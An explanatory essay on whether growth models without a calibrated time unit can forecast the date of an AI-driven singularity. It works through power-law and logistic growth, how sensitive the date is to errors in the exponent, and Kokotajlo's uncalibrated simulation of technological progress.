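# Can growth models without a calibrated time scale forecast the date of a singularity?

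## What are growth models, singularities and calibration?

A growth model is a rule, usually an equation or a computer simulation, for calculating how a quantity such as population, economic output or technology changes, given its present level. Economists use growth models to study why output rises over decades and centuries. A smaller literature uses them to examine whether technology, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), might advance so quickly that people would speak of a singularity, or whether progress might instead stagnate, slowing towards zero.

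Some of these models use years as their unit of time. Others use abstract steps that nobody has tied to measurements, so a step could stand for a day or a century.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity's growth rate, g, is its proportional change per unit of time. An economy whose output goes from 100 to 102 in a year grows at 2% a year. The doubling time is the time the quantity would take to double at its present growth rate. For continuous growth, it equals ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g. Growth of 2% a year therefore means a doubling in about 35 years, and growth of 7% a year means a doubling in about 10.

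Both numbers carry a unit of time. "Growth of 2%" is incomplete until someone adds "a year" or "a century".

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Much of the recent work on AI starts from a single equation, which the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses to sort the possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the quantity and dA/dt is the speed at which it changes. To find that speed, raise the present level of A to the power r and multiply by k. If A counts multiples of its starting level, so that it begins at 1, then the rate constant k is simply the growth rate at the start, for example 0.1 per year. The growth exponent r has no unit of time in it. It fixes how the growth rate responds as the quantity gets bigger, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

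g = kA^(r−1)

When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. At r = 0 the curve is a straight line, and at r = ½ it is a quadratic. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time.

When r is above 1, the growth rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. At r = 2, each takes half as long. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Growth with r above 1 is called hyperbolic, and its curve reaches infinity at a finite time t*. If A starts at 1, t* = 1/((r−1)k).

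The numbers below are invented. All three curves start at 1 with k = 0.1 per unit of time.

| Units of time elapsed | r = 0.5 (slower than exponential) | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 50 | 12.25 | 148 | no value |

Halfway to the point where it becomes infinite, the hyperbola is only about a fifth higher than the exponential. Nearly all of the hyperbola's growth comes in the last tenth of the time before that point.

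The usual explanation for r exceeding 1 is a feedback loop. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the very long run the growth rate of population had been roughly proportional to population itself, which corresponds to r = 2 in the equation.

The AI version of the loop works through research labour. In a standard economic model of research, more researchers produce more ideas, but ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth in technology. If AI systems do the research, each gain in their efficiency lets the same computers do more of it, so the workforce grows with the technology. Ord shows that the exponent then becomes r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how strongly output responds to extra researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β.

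The equation dA/dt = kA^r is a convenient choice, and some conclusions depend on it. Any growth of this form that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite time. Ord points out that growth under dA/dt = A log A, which does not have this form, is faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

### The S-shaped curve

The simplest picture of stagnation adds a ceiling. In the logistic equation,

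dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

K is the highest level the quantity can approach. While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As A nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows, which gives the curve its S shape. With the same invented numbers and K set to 10, the logistic curve reaches 1.55 after 5 units, against 1.65 for the exponential. It climbs fastest at around unit 22, when it passes 5, and by unit 50 it has reached 9.4 and almost stopped growing.

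*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2013) reviews a wide range of such models. Sandberg considers the argument that knowledge has a ceiling because the universe may contain only a finite number of useful facts, so each discovery leaves fewer to make. He finds an upper limit on knowledge or culture less obvious than one on material growth. Material growth is limited because even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only as the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes.

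The growth rate can also fall without a ceiling on the quantity. In the r = 0.5 column of the table, the quantity keeps rising for ever, but its growth rate drops from 10% per unit at the start to under 3% by unit 50.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a finite-time singularity is a property of a growth equation, the time t* at which the quantity it describes becomes infinite.

Futurists use the word for something in the world, and they do not agree on what. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whom Sandberg credits with coining "technological singularity" in a 1993 essay, already used several meanings at once. Sandberg found nine in the literature:

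- technological growth that is exponential or faster
- technology that speeds up the development of better technology
- an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems improve themselves again and again
- the arrival of an intelligence greater than the human one
- a horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future
- a shift to a new form of organisation, such as a successor to humanity
- a crisis that growing complexity and interconnection bring on
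- the midpoint of a large S-curve, where acceleration turns into deceleration
- progress that becomes infinite in finite time

Only the last is a mathematical singularity, and Sandberg notes that few people, if any, think it plausible. The midpoint of an S-curve is nearly the opposite of a mathematical singularity. Sandberg complains that, because the word is the same, critics assume every technological singularity involves an infinity and dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. In AI forecasting, the relevant sense is a hypothetical period of extremely fast, AI-driven change, which need not involve an infinity.

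Each kind of singularity can occur without the other. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which machines can replace human workers. According to Sandberg's summary, he found that it would double in months, while today's economy takes years. Growth that fast would be an upheaval, but it does not require a curve that reaches infinity.

A real quantity can also pass through a mathematical singularity without the world changing much. Ord gives the example of a machine's average time between failures. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable on some set of tasks, this measure goes to infinity, even though the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100%.

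### Why modellers do not take the infinity literally

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes an AI's capability will become infinite on a given date. Researchers usually expect the equation to stop matching reality before t*, perhaps because the quantity nears a ceiling and the hyperbola flattens into an S-curve. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) start from a model of automated AI research by Chan and colleagues, and report that Chan's group also interprets the infinite point as where the model breaks down.

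The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose work Sandberg discusses, take the stricter view that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible and that a plausible model must never produce it. They also require that knowledge not have started from nothing at a finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 violates the first condition and an exponent below 1 violates the second, so only exponential growth, which has an exponent of exactly 1, meets both.

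Sandberg replies that this requires a highly simplified model to hold for all time, which seems unwarranted. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which physicists take as signs of where the theories stop applying. The reply looks right, because a hyperbola can describe centuries of data well and fail afterwards. Ord counts it as a success if it fits a substantial stretch of the path better than equally simple curves do.

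t* can be informative even if nothing ever becomes infinite. Suppose the r = 2 curve in the table holds until the quantity has grown a hundredfold and then breaks. It breaks at 9.9, just before the infinite point at 10, so t* is a good marker for the period of fastest change. If the curve breaks when the quantity has only doubled, it breaks at 5, and t* is a poor marker for that period. Using t* as a forecast therefore assumes that the equation will hold for most of the growth.

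### Calibration

Calibrating a model means using measurements to set its free parameters, including its time scale. For the equation dA/dt = kA^r, this requires finding values for r and k, where k sets the time scale in years or months.

Li and colleagues work through the procedure with numbers they call illustrations, not forecasts. They take the central estimates of Chan's group, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make the growth exponent 1.39, and assume a doubling time of 4.5 months. Dividing 0.693 by 4.5 gives a starting growth rate of 0.154 per month, and 1/(0.39 × 0.154) puts the infinite point 16.65 months away. With a doubling time of 4.5 years, the same calculation gives 16.65 years.

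Even the phrase "a doubling time of 4.5 months" is ambiguous. If it describes the starting pace, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months, because growth accelerates. If it means that a full doubling was observed to take 4.5 months, the starting pace was slower and the infinite point comes later, at 19 months. Someone who mistakes the figure for a growth rate of 1/4.5 per month would put the infinite point at 11.54 months.

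In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modelled a community of human researchers joined by machines of similar ability, in which computing power per dollar improves faster as the community grows. Sandberg calibrates the model by assuming that computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, but the date of the singularity also depends on spending. If spending at first adds as much research capacity each year as the whole human community has, the singularity arrives in under five years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and at a hundredth more than twenty-one.

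Time in Solomonoff's model starts when machines reach near-human ability. The results are intervals after that milestone, so turning them into calendar dates requires a separate forecast of when machines will reach it.

Many simulations have no k to measure. They run in time steps, and at each step the program applies its rules to the current state to produce the next one. If technology grows by 3% a step, it doubles in about 23 steps, which could be 23 days or 23 centuries. Ord makes the general point that the steps have no direct meaning for the world until the modeller specifies how the number of steps maps onto time. The steps need not be equal in length.

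### Why AI forecasters want a date

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the research institute GovAI's summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, warns that years of AI progress could take place within months or less and urges heads of government to prepare. Its evidence includes a report by the AI company Anthropic that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. How to prepare depends a good deal on whether the explosion is two years away or fifty.

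Models with measured inputs do produce dates. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, forecasts when more than 99% of AI research and development will be automated. It uses current growth rates in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and its median date is late 2032. Automation on that scale might or might not set off a singularity, and the forecast's accuracy depends on the measured rates and the model's assumptions.

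The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had no such inputs when he posted *simulation of technological progress work in progress* on the forum LessWrong. A commenter objected that because the model had no time scale, stagnation could come next year or in 100,000 years. Kokotajlo agreed that the model was too abstract to predict a singularity in a particular year such as 2045.

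## Why does a model without a time unit give no date?

A commenter told Kokotajlo that stagnation could come next year or in 100,000 years. The complaint was about units, and changing the units is enough to prove that it applies equally to singularities.

### Changing the clock

Take dA/dt = kA^r with t in years, and suppose someone would rather count time in units that each last c years. Call the time on this new clock s, so that t = cs. At any given level of A, the speed per new unit is c times the speed per year:

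dA/ds = c × dA/dt = (ck)A^r

This is the original equation with ck in place of k. For example, a rate constant of 0.02 per year becomes 2 per century. The exponent r is the same, and A passes through the same levels in the same order.

In an uncalibrated model, c is unknown. The invented r = 2 curve in the earlier table reaches infinity after 10 units, which is one year if a unit lasts a tenth of a year and 100,000 years if a unit lasts 10,000 years. The column of numbers is identical in both cases, so we can't work out the date from it.

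Ege Erdil's essay *hyperbolic takeoff*, which uses growth models to estimate how quickly AI might transform the economy, applies the same point to history. If human civilisation had run a thousand times faster, its rate constant would have been a thousand times higher, but the estimated exponent would have been the same.

The same argument applies to any rule of the form dA/dt = k × h(A), where h can be any function the modeller chooses, not just a power of A. The logistic equation has this form, so without a time unit it gives no date for stagnation either.

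A calendar date also requires a starting point. The right-hand side of the equation does not contain t, so if a curve solves the equation, the same curve shifted fifty years later does too. A forecaster therefore has to find out both how long a time unit lasts and where on the curve the world is now.

### The general formula for t*

Ord derives the time to a singularity for any equation dA/dt = f(A). At level A the quantity grows at speed f(A), so a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives

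t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the rule has the form f(A) = k × h(A), then k comes out of the integral:

t* = (1/k) × ∫ dA/h(A), from A₀ to ∞

When A is measured in multiples of a reference level, the remaining integral has no units, so only 1/k is measured in years or months. If the integral is infinite, no value of k produces a singularity, but if it is finite, the singularity can be any length of time away, depending on k.

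For h(A) = A^r with r above 1, the integral is A₀^(1−r)/(r−1). Setting A₀ to 1 gives t* = 1/((r−1)k), the formula from the background section.

The scale factor matters a great deal to anyone living through the growth. Ord considers a case in which AI systems doing AI research speed up progress tenfold, so a trajectory A(t) becomes A(10t). The curve keeps its shape, but a decade of progress now happens every year, which he thinks would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. A model that fixes only the shape cannot distinguish A(t) from A(10t).

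### One growth rate and one exponent

There is a more useful version of the formula, because k is awkward to measure directly. Start the clock today, with A at its present level. The time remaining is then

T = A^(1−r)/((r−1)k)

Since the present growth rate is g = kA^(r−1), this simplifies to

T = 1/((r−1)g)

Both k and A no longer appear. If the equation holds, one measured growth rate and the exponent are enough to calculate a date. For something that grows at 2% a year, 1/g is 50 years, so the singularity is 50 years away at r = 2, 100 years at r = 1.5 and 500 years at r = 1.1.

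Erdil starts this calculation around 1 CE, when he assumes the world economy was growing at 0.1% a year, which makes 1/g a thousand years. An exponent of 2 would then have produced a singularity around the year 1000, and an exponent of 1.5 would have produced one around 2000. He uses the absence of a singularity so far as evidence against high exponents. On these numbers, the exponent r would have to be below about 1.49. But nobody recorded the growth rate at the time, and if it was 0.05% a year, the limit rises to about 1.99.

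The exponent and the growth rate also have to describe the same quantity. Suppose A has r = 2 and grows at 2% a year. Then B = A² grows at 4% a year and has an exponent of 1.5. The time remaining calculated from B is 1/(0.5 × 0.04) = 50 years, the same as for A. A forecaster who combined the exponent of A with the growth rate of B would get 25 years.

This makes it risky to borrow an exponent from another system. Erdil suggests that the exponent might be the same for many self-improving systems that run at different speeds, because it has no unit of time. He takes its value from the history of human civilisation and uses revenue and investment figures from around 2021 to estimate a new rate constant for AI. On this estimate, AI runs about a hundred times faster than human civilisation. If AI able to replace human effort had arrived then, and all world output had gone into improving it, the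 estimate implies that the singularity would have followed in eight months. Erdil calls the spending assumption "fishy" because spending on that scale would drive up prices.

A number without a unit can still vary from one setting to another. In the research model from the background section, the exponent depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which could easily differ between AI research and the rest of human activity.

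Changing the measure can create the infinity, as with the machine whose time between failures became infinite. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) describes a chess program whose intelligence I rises steadily to a maximum of 1. Its intelligence goes to infinity only if it is measured as 1/(1−I) instead. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible, because the last small improvement is no more dramatic than earlier ones.

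### How errors in the exponent grow

An error in g changes the forecast fairly little. If the true growth rate is 10% higher than measured (2.2% instead of 2%), the singularity comes about 9% sooner, whatever the exponent. An error in r can have a much larger effect, because the formula divides by r − 1. The table shows how an error of 0.05 in r changes the forecast when g is 2% a year.

| Estimated r | Years remaining | If r is really 0.05 higher | If r is really 0.05 lower |
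|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 48 | 53 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 91 | 111 |
| 1.1 | 500 | 333 | 1,000 |
| 1.05 | 1,000 | 500 | never |

The error moves the date by two or three years at r = 2 and by centuries at r = 1.1. At r = 1.05, it can leave the model with no singularity. If a forecaster thinks every value of r between 1 and 1.2 is equally likely, the median time remaining is 500 years, but the average is infinite.

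How precisely can anyone measure r? Under the power law, T has to fall by one year every year, and since T is 1/g divided by r − 1, the quantity 1/g has to fall by r − 1 every year. The exponent therefore shows up as a change in the growth rate. If growth goes from g₁ to g₂ over some period, the time remaining at the end of it is

T = length of the period × g₁/(g₂ − g₁)

If annual growth rises from 2% to 2.1% over a decade, the formula gives 200 years. If it rises to 2.2%, the formula gives 100. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point, well within the error of many economic statistics, halves the answer. Ord makes a similar complaint about AI, where behaviour near the borderline is extremely sensitive to small differences and the available measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy.

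### Choosing another equation

Even perfect measurements of g and r would describe only the present. The formula for T assumes that growth will follow the same power law until the singularity, but other equations can match that law's present values exactly.

In each row of the next table, A is 1 today and grows at 2% a year. The middle column gives the exponent someone would measure today, which is the percentage by which the speed dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%.

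| Equation for dA/dt | Exponent measured today | Time until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 × A² | 2 | 50 years |
| 0.02 × A(1 + ln A) | 2 | never |
| 0.02 × A | 1 | never |
| 0.02 × e^(A−1) | 1 | 50 years |

The first two rows look the same today, and so do the last two. The fourth row is more surprising because it looks like ordinary exponential growth but reaches infinity in 50 years. Ord states the general result that whether a process has a singularity depends on f(A) over its whole range, so no measurement over a finite stretch can settle the question without strong assumptions about the equation. He still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, which seems fair, but it is weak evidence about a date.

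Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. According to the power-law formula applied to the last two figures, the measure would reach infinity in about two months. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure never reaches infinity.

The model in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) produces a specific date but has the same problem. In this model, AI improves exponentially while humans design it, because the designers' intelligence stays constant. Once AI matches their intelligence, it takes over the design work, and its own intelligence starts to drive its growth.

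Kendiukhov calibrates the first stage with processor performance, which he takes to double every 18 months. He compares a median estimate of the brain's computing power with the supercomputers of the time and concludes that machines need 100 times more computing power to match it. At that rate, the first stage lasts about 10 years. The second stage has r = 2, so it lasts 1/g, or 2.16 years, and the singularity arrives after about 12 years in total.

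He calls these figures an illustration. The date depends little on the estimate of human intelligence, which looks like the weakest input. Because growth in the first stage is exponential, an error of a factor of ten shifts the date by less than five years. The exponent in the second stage matters more. With r = 1.1 and the same growth rate at the handover, that stage would last almost 22 years instead of two. If the growth rate depended only on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, there would be no singularity.

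Kendiukhov accepts that past growth cannot be used to tell which of these equations is right. As long as the designers are human, their intelligence is constant, so any of the equations can reproduce the observed growth with some value of k. He hopes that AI will begin to speed up its own development before it reaches the human level, so that researchers can observe how the growth rate responds. That would help, although the table above suggests that even a good early measurement would not determine the later part of the curve.

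### What survives a change of units

Many of a growth model's predictions do not involve k, and an uncalibrated model can make these as well as a calibrated one can.

In the power-law model, r alone determines whether growth is slower than exponential, exponential or hyperbolic. More generally, a model has a singularity if the integral of 1/h(A) is finite. Because k is outside that integral, it doesn't affect whether there is a singularity.

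Changing the time unit doesn't change the order of events, because it multiplies every time by the same positive number. If A passes 10 before it passes 100 when time is measured in days, it also does so when time is measured in centuries. This holds only for events on the same clock. If one model describes AI capabilities in abstract steps and another describes safety research in its own abstract steps, the models don't determine which will be ready first, because that depends on the relative lengths of their steps.

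A model without a time unit can still give the ratios of doubling times, because the unit cancels when one duration is divided by another. In the power-law model, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That is half as long at r = 2, 71% as long at r = 1.5 and 93% as long at r = 1.1. Each doubling also takes a fixed share of the time remaining before the singularity, equal to 1 − 2^(1−r). Erdil's figures are eight months to a singularity and around 70 days for the first doubling of world output. That doubling takes about 29% of the total, which matches the formula at r = 1.5. If his estimate of k were ten times too high, both durations would be ten times longer, but the share would still be 29%.

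A graph without dates also shows these ratios. When doubling time is plotted against the size of the economy on logarithmic axes, the power law gives a straight line with a slope of −(r−1). Changing the unit of time moves the line up or down but doesn't change its slope. A comment under the blog post *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* links to a graph of this sort, with the logarithm of output instead of the year on the horizontal axis, and reports the same pattern as in the version with dates.

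A model without a time unit can still give the number of doublings before a limit, because that number depends only on levels. If a ceiling lies 1,000 times above the present level, it is about ten doublings away, whether those take a year or a millennium. The exponent r then determines what share of the time to t*, the point where the model becomes infinite, those ten doublings take. At r = 2 they take 99.9% of it, so the ceiling and t* nearly coincide. At r = 1.1 they take only half.

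*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* covers a debate in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a forecast that relies on order and ratios. He gives the lengths of future doublings of world output in years, but no date. World output currently doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects a full four-year doubling to finish before the first one-year doubling begins, and an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year one.

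In the power-law model, both forecasts come true if each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the one before, which means an exponent of 3 or less. Either both come true or neither does, because eight to two is the same ratio as four to one. Erdil, however, gave the eight-year version a probability of 75% and the four-year version only 50%, and he had not expected his simulations to show a difference. A likely reason is that the exponent in those simulations rises over time as AI takes over more tasks. The speed of that rise is a second time scale, so the length of a doubling in years matters again, and one forecast can come true without the other.

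### Calendar years, research effort and subjective time

All the changes of unit so far have replaced one steady clock with another. A clock that speeds up relative to the calendar can change the exponent, and so can change whether the model has a singularity.

Hutter discusses an argument that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years, and each doubling takes researchers two years of work. If AI systems do the research and run on the computers they improve, each doubling takes two years of their subjective time. After the first doubling, they think twice as fast, so the next takes only one calendar year. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the whole series fits into four years.

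Written as equations, the argument has two parts. Let s be the subjective time of the AI researchers and A their speed compared with the start. Per subjective year, growth is exponential:

dA/ds = kA

Subjective time, however, passes A times as fast as calendar time, so ds/dt = A. Multiplying the two gives

dA/dt = kA²

The exponent is 1 on the researchers' clock and 2 on the calendar. The researchers see steady doublings for ever, and people outside see a singularity. (If speed rises smoothly instead of jumping at the end of each doubling, the infinite point comes after 2.9 years, not four.)

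Time can also be measured in research effort, and the shape of growth again depends on the clock. In the model of automated research from the background section, the exponent is 1 + λ − β in calendar time. Suppose instead that time advances by one unit for each unit of research input, adjusted for λ, the response to extra researchers. The clock then includes the feedback from a growing workforce, so the exponent is only 1 − β. With the central estimate of β from Chan's group, this is −0.01, so progress that is hyperbolic in calendar time is very nearly linear in research effort.

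Hutter imagines a simulated society running on computers that keep getting faster, so that its inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together. He argues that without an external clock, this equal speed-up has no net effect. The inhabitants would notice it only if they could see the outside world, which would appear to slow down. If the speed-up were hyperbolic, an infinite subjective future would fit into a finite stretch of real time, and the outside world would seem to them to stop. Hutter distinguishes this explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, which might not happen at all.

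For most purposes, calendar time is still the right measure, because the people who would have to respond live by it. Ord worries that automated research would speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside AI companies and society's ability to adapt. Counting in subjective years would hide that difference in speed.

Yudkowsky's argument is also most open to attack where it converts subjective time to calendar time, because it assumes that everything the researchers wait for speeds up along with them. Ord points out practical limits on how quickly manufacturers can produce faster chips, especially when the chips need a new production method. If a new chip takes a year to make however fast its designers think, dA/ds = kA no longer describes their progress, even though ds/dt = A still describes their thinking.

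## What can a simulation with arbitrary time steps predict?

Kokotajlo's simulation runs in time steps that he never calibrated to years. He wrote it in 2020, hoping to learn something about intelligence explosions. It was his first coding project, and he published it unfinished to get feedback.

### The rules

In *simulation of technological progress work in progress*, research consists of projects, and each project is a list of tasks of various types. When civilisation finishes every task on a project's list, it gets a bonus that lets it do new types of task and do some old types faster.

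The program generates the projects, task lists, speeds and bonuses at random. For each bonus, it picks a set of tasks and a new speed for each one, also at random. Civilisation adopts a new speed only if it is faster than the current one. If civilisation can do five calculations a step and the program draws eight, the speed rises to eight, but a later draw of six changes nothing. The faster civilisation already is at a task, the more projects it has to finish, on average, before it improves again.

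Other rules also make progress harder over time. Difficult projects need exponentially more tasks, of exponentially more kinds, and civilisation tends to finish easy projects first. But each bonus speeds up later projects, and each new type of task opens up projects that were impossible before, some of them easy.

The user can put some types of task off limits to improvement, either for good or until technology reaches a certain level. The user also chooses how much research goes on:

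- civilisation works on every project it is able to do
- it works on 100 doable projects at a time, which represents a fixed budget
- its research effort grows with the number of projects it has completed
- its research effort grows with the average speed of its technology

### What happened in the runs

The number of completed projects usually grew exponentially or faster. In some runs, it followed what looked like a steady exponential and then turned vertical, even on a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line. Kokotajlo calls this a singularity. Some runs stagnated, but only extremely early, and he never saw steady exponential growth give way to stagnation. Changing the settings affected how long everything took but rarely the shape of the curve.

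He describes these findings as a vague impression from a handful of runs, which he did not compare systematically. So few runs can miss a common outcome. If a quarter of all runs stagnated late, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten runs. If he had seen no late stagnation in 100 runs, he could have been fairly confident that it happens in less than 3% of them overall.

The simulation can complete only a finite number of projects in a step, so it never reaches infinity, even where its graph looks vertical. A line that looks vertical could be a hyperbola, a much faster exponential or the steep part of an S-curve. In the comments, Kokotajlo wondered whether some of his graphs were really logistic curves.

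Kokotajlo could have checked whether growth was hyperbolic by counting the steps in each doubling, which requires no time unit. Doublings that take 40, 20, 10 and 5 steps fit a hyperbola with r = 2. If they take 40, 40, 40, 5, 5 and 5 steps, one exponential has replaced another, with no sign of a singularity. One commenter judged by eye that the curves were hyperbolic, like the long-run history of world output. Kokotajlo mostly agreed, but said that a few runs had grown exponentially at a steady rate before the turn.

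The choice of measure matters too. While the number of completed projects soared, the share of tasks that research had made faster usually rose from 0 to 100% in a jumpy but roughly straight line. That share could never have shown a singularity, because it cannot exceed 100%. But the number of completed projects isn't neutral either, since it counts trivial and momentous projects equally.

### Matching steps to years

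A modeller can get a date from such a program by finding a stretch of the run that resembles the recent past and matching the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that completed projects double every 40 steps and that something comparable in the world doubles every 20 years. One step is then half a year. If growth in the run turns vertical 300 steps later, the forecast is 150 years. Another run with the same doubling time might turn vertical after only 60 steps, giving a forecast of 30 years.

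The calculation is

years until the turn = (steps until the turn / steps per doubling) × observed doubling time

The simulation supplies only the ratio in brackets, which is 7.5 in the first run and 1.5 in the second. If a change of settings made the first run half as fast throughout, it would double every 80 steps and turn after 600, and the forecast would still be 150 years. When the date comes from matching doubling times, a setting affects it only by changing the ratio. Kokotajlo says that his settings mostly affected how long things took, but his post gives no figures for the ratio.

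The modeller also has to decide what a completed project corresponds to in the world. The table applies three doubling times to the same two invented runs: the current doubling time of world output, Sandberg's assumed doubling time for computing power per dollar, and the one used in Li and colleagues' illustration of AI progress.

| Quantity matched to completed projects | Doubling time | Length of a step | Turn after 300 steps | Turn after 60 steps |
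|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 25 years | 7.5 months | 188 years | 38 years |
| Computing power per dollar | 4 years | 5 weeks | 30 years | 6 years |
| AI progress | 4.5 months | 3.4 days | 2.8 years | 7 months |

Nothing in the program favours one row over another.

Even with the right row, the modeller has to know where the world is now on the run. Every point on a steady exponential looks the same, so people who see a doubling every 20 years could be 300, 60 or three steps from the turn. On a hyperbola, the doublings get shorter, which gives some indication of how much time is left. The runs with an abrupt turn are therefore the hardest to date.

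An early warning sign would help, but growth can take off without the one Kokotajlo thought he had found. At first, progress seemed to take off when civilisation could do almost every type of task and was improving at it. That would fit Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a tenth of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can never go more than ten times faster, so removing the last bottlenecks can speed it up greatly. But he then found that growth took off even with a substantial fraction of tasks off limits, which left him without an explanation for the takeoff.

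One possible reason is that civilisation can complete many projects that avoid the bottlenecks. If a fifth of all task types are off limits, a project that needs three random types has a 51% chance of avoiding the blocked ones, while a project that needs 30 has a chance of about 0.1%. The total can then rise rapidly through small projects while large ones remain slow. Whether real research has enough valuable small projects is an empirical question. Kokotajlo also worried about an error in the other direction, because each of his projects has just one list of tasks, whereas real researchers can often find another route, for example by replacing a lot of thought with a brute-force search on a computer.

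### Is a slowdown unlikely after long exponential growth?

The commenter who objected that stagnation could come next year or in 100,000 years also suggested asking 1,000 programmers to each quickly write a model of technological progress, then counting how many of the models grow exponentially and later stagnate. The programmers might base their models on completing tasks, extracting resources or random differential equations. He thought the count would, at best, indicate how strongly to favour continued growth before looking at the details of a particular case.

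Kokotajlo replied that this was roughly his hope. He thought the model could not give a date but might show that, after a long period of exponential growth, a slowdown is very unlikely and a dramatic acceleration quite likely, unless the civilisation is reaching fundamental physical limits in almost everything it does.

A claim of this sort can be made without a time unit, as long as "a long period" means a number of doublings. But it requires counting models in some collection, and the choice of collection can largely determine the answer.

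In an invented example, a technology has grown a thousandfold and will keep growing exponentially until it hits a ceiling of unknown height. Two modellers who have seen the same growth reach different estimates of the chance that it stops before the next tenfold increase. Both treat every remaining factor of ten as equally likely to contain the ceiling. The first considers ceilings up to a million times the starting level, which leaves three factors of ten and a chance of one in three. The second allows ceilings up to 10^30 times the starting level, which leaves 27 factors of ten and a chance of under 4%.

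Having a thousand programmers write models would not solve this problem, because their habits would determine which models the collection contained. Models without a ceiling are easier to write, and the commenter asked how much extra weight that simplicity deserves. Nobody in the thread carried out the exercise. Participants in a later LessWrong discussion gathered several mathematical models of progress but did not count how many ended in stagnation.

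Kokotajlo's program is weak evidence for his claim. He acknowledged that he might never have seen growth followed by stagnation because he hadn't looked hard for it, and he considered building a version that would produce it. "Very unlikely" is too strong until someone builds that version and compares its assumptions with those of the original.

### A hidden assumption that decides the shape

Kokotajlo's results hardly changed with the settings on the screen, but he worried that they might depend on assumptions he had made hastily, such as the probability distributions from which the program generates its projects. A much simpler model shows how serious this dependence could be.

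Suppose there is only one type of task, every project takes the same amount of work and the research budget is fixed. Each completed project draws a new research speed at random, and civilisation keeps the highest speed drawn so far. If P is the number of completed projects, dP/dt is proportional to that highest speed. How P grows then depends on how often very high speeds are drawn.

| Chance that a draw exceeds speed v | Typical best speed after P projects | Growth of completed projects |
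|---|---|---|
| Zero above some limit | Levels off | A straight line in the end |
| e^(−v) | Grows like ln P | Slightly faster than a straight line |
| 1/v² | Grows like √P | r = ½, slower than exponential |
| 1/v | Grows like P | r = 1, exponential |
| 1/√v | Grows like P² | r = 2, infinite in finite time |

The rules differ between rows only in the distribution of the draws, yet the results range from a straight line to a singularity.

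Suppose the modeller tests the model by raising the budget from 100 projects at a time to 1,000. The model then completes projects ten times as fast, which multiplies k by ten and leaves r unchanged. The curve keeps the same shape in every such test, so the modeller could easily conclude that the shape is robust, even though the tests changed only the speed.

Kokotajlo's program is considerably more complex than the simple model. He says he typically used exponential distributions. If his speeds follow one, as in the second row, the simple model has no singularity, so his vertical runs must depend partly on the program's other rules, perhaps the steady supply of new, easy projects. Changing one rule at a time would be an easy way to test this.

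### Results that do not need a clock

A program without a time scale can prove that something is possible. A single run may be enough, so it doesn't matter much that Kokotajlo made only a handful. He had predicted that progress would slow down a lot if research effort could not grow, and was surprised to see apparent singularities even with 100 projects at a time. In the comments, he called this the biggest change in his thinking. The result puzzled him because he remembered reading that a larger economy, which can support more researchers, best explained past growth.

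The last row of the table shows the same thing without relying on a graph's appearance, since the budget there is fixed and r is 2. A singularity on a fixed research budget is also mathematically possible in the standard economic model of research. With a constant workforce, the model's exponent of 1 − β is above 1 only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. The central estimate of β from Chan's group, the best available for AI research, is 1.01, which is evidence against such a singularity.

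Kokotajlo also designed the program to answer some common criticisms of the intelligence explosion argument. Critics had said that it treats intelligence as a single thing, imagines one general AI system instead of many specialised tools, and assumes the explosion will begin only after AI reaches the human level. His program has many separate skills and no human level, and it still produced explosive growth. This changed his mind only slightly, because he had already given those criticisms little weight.

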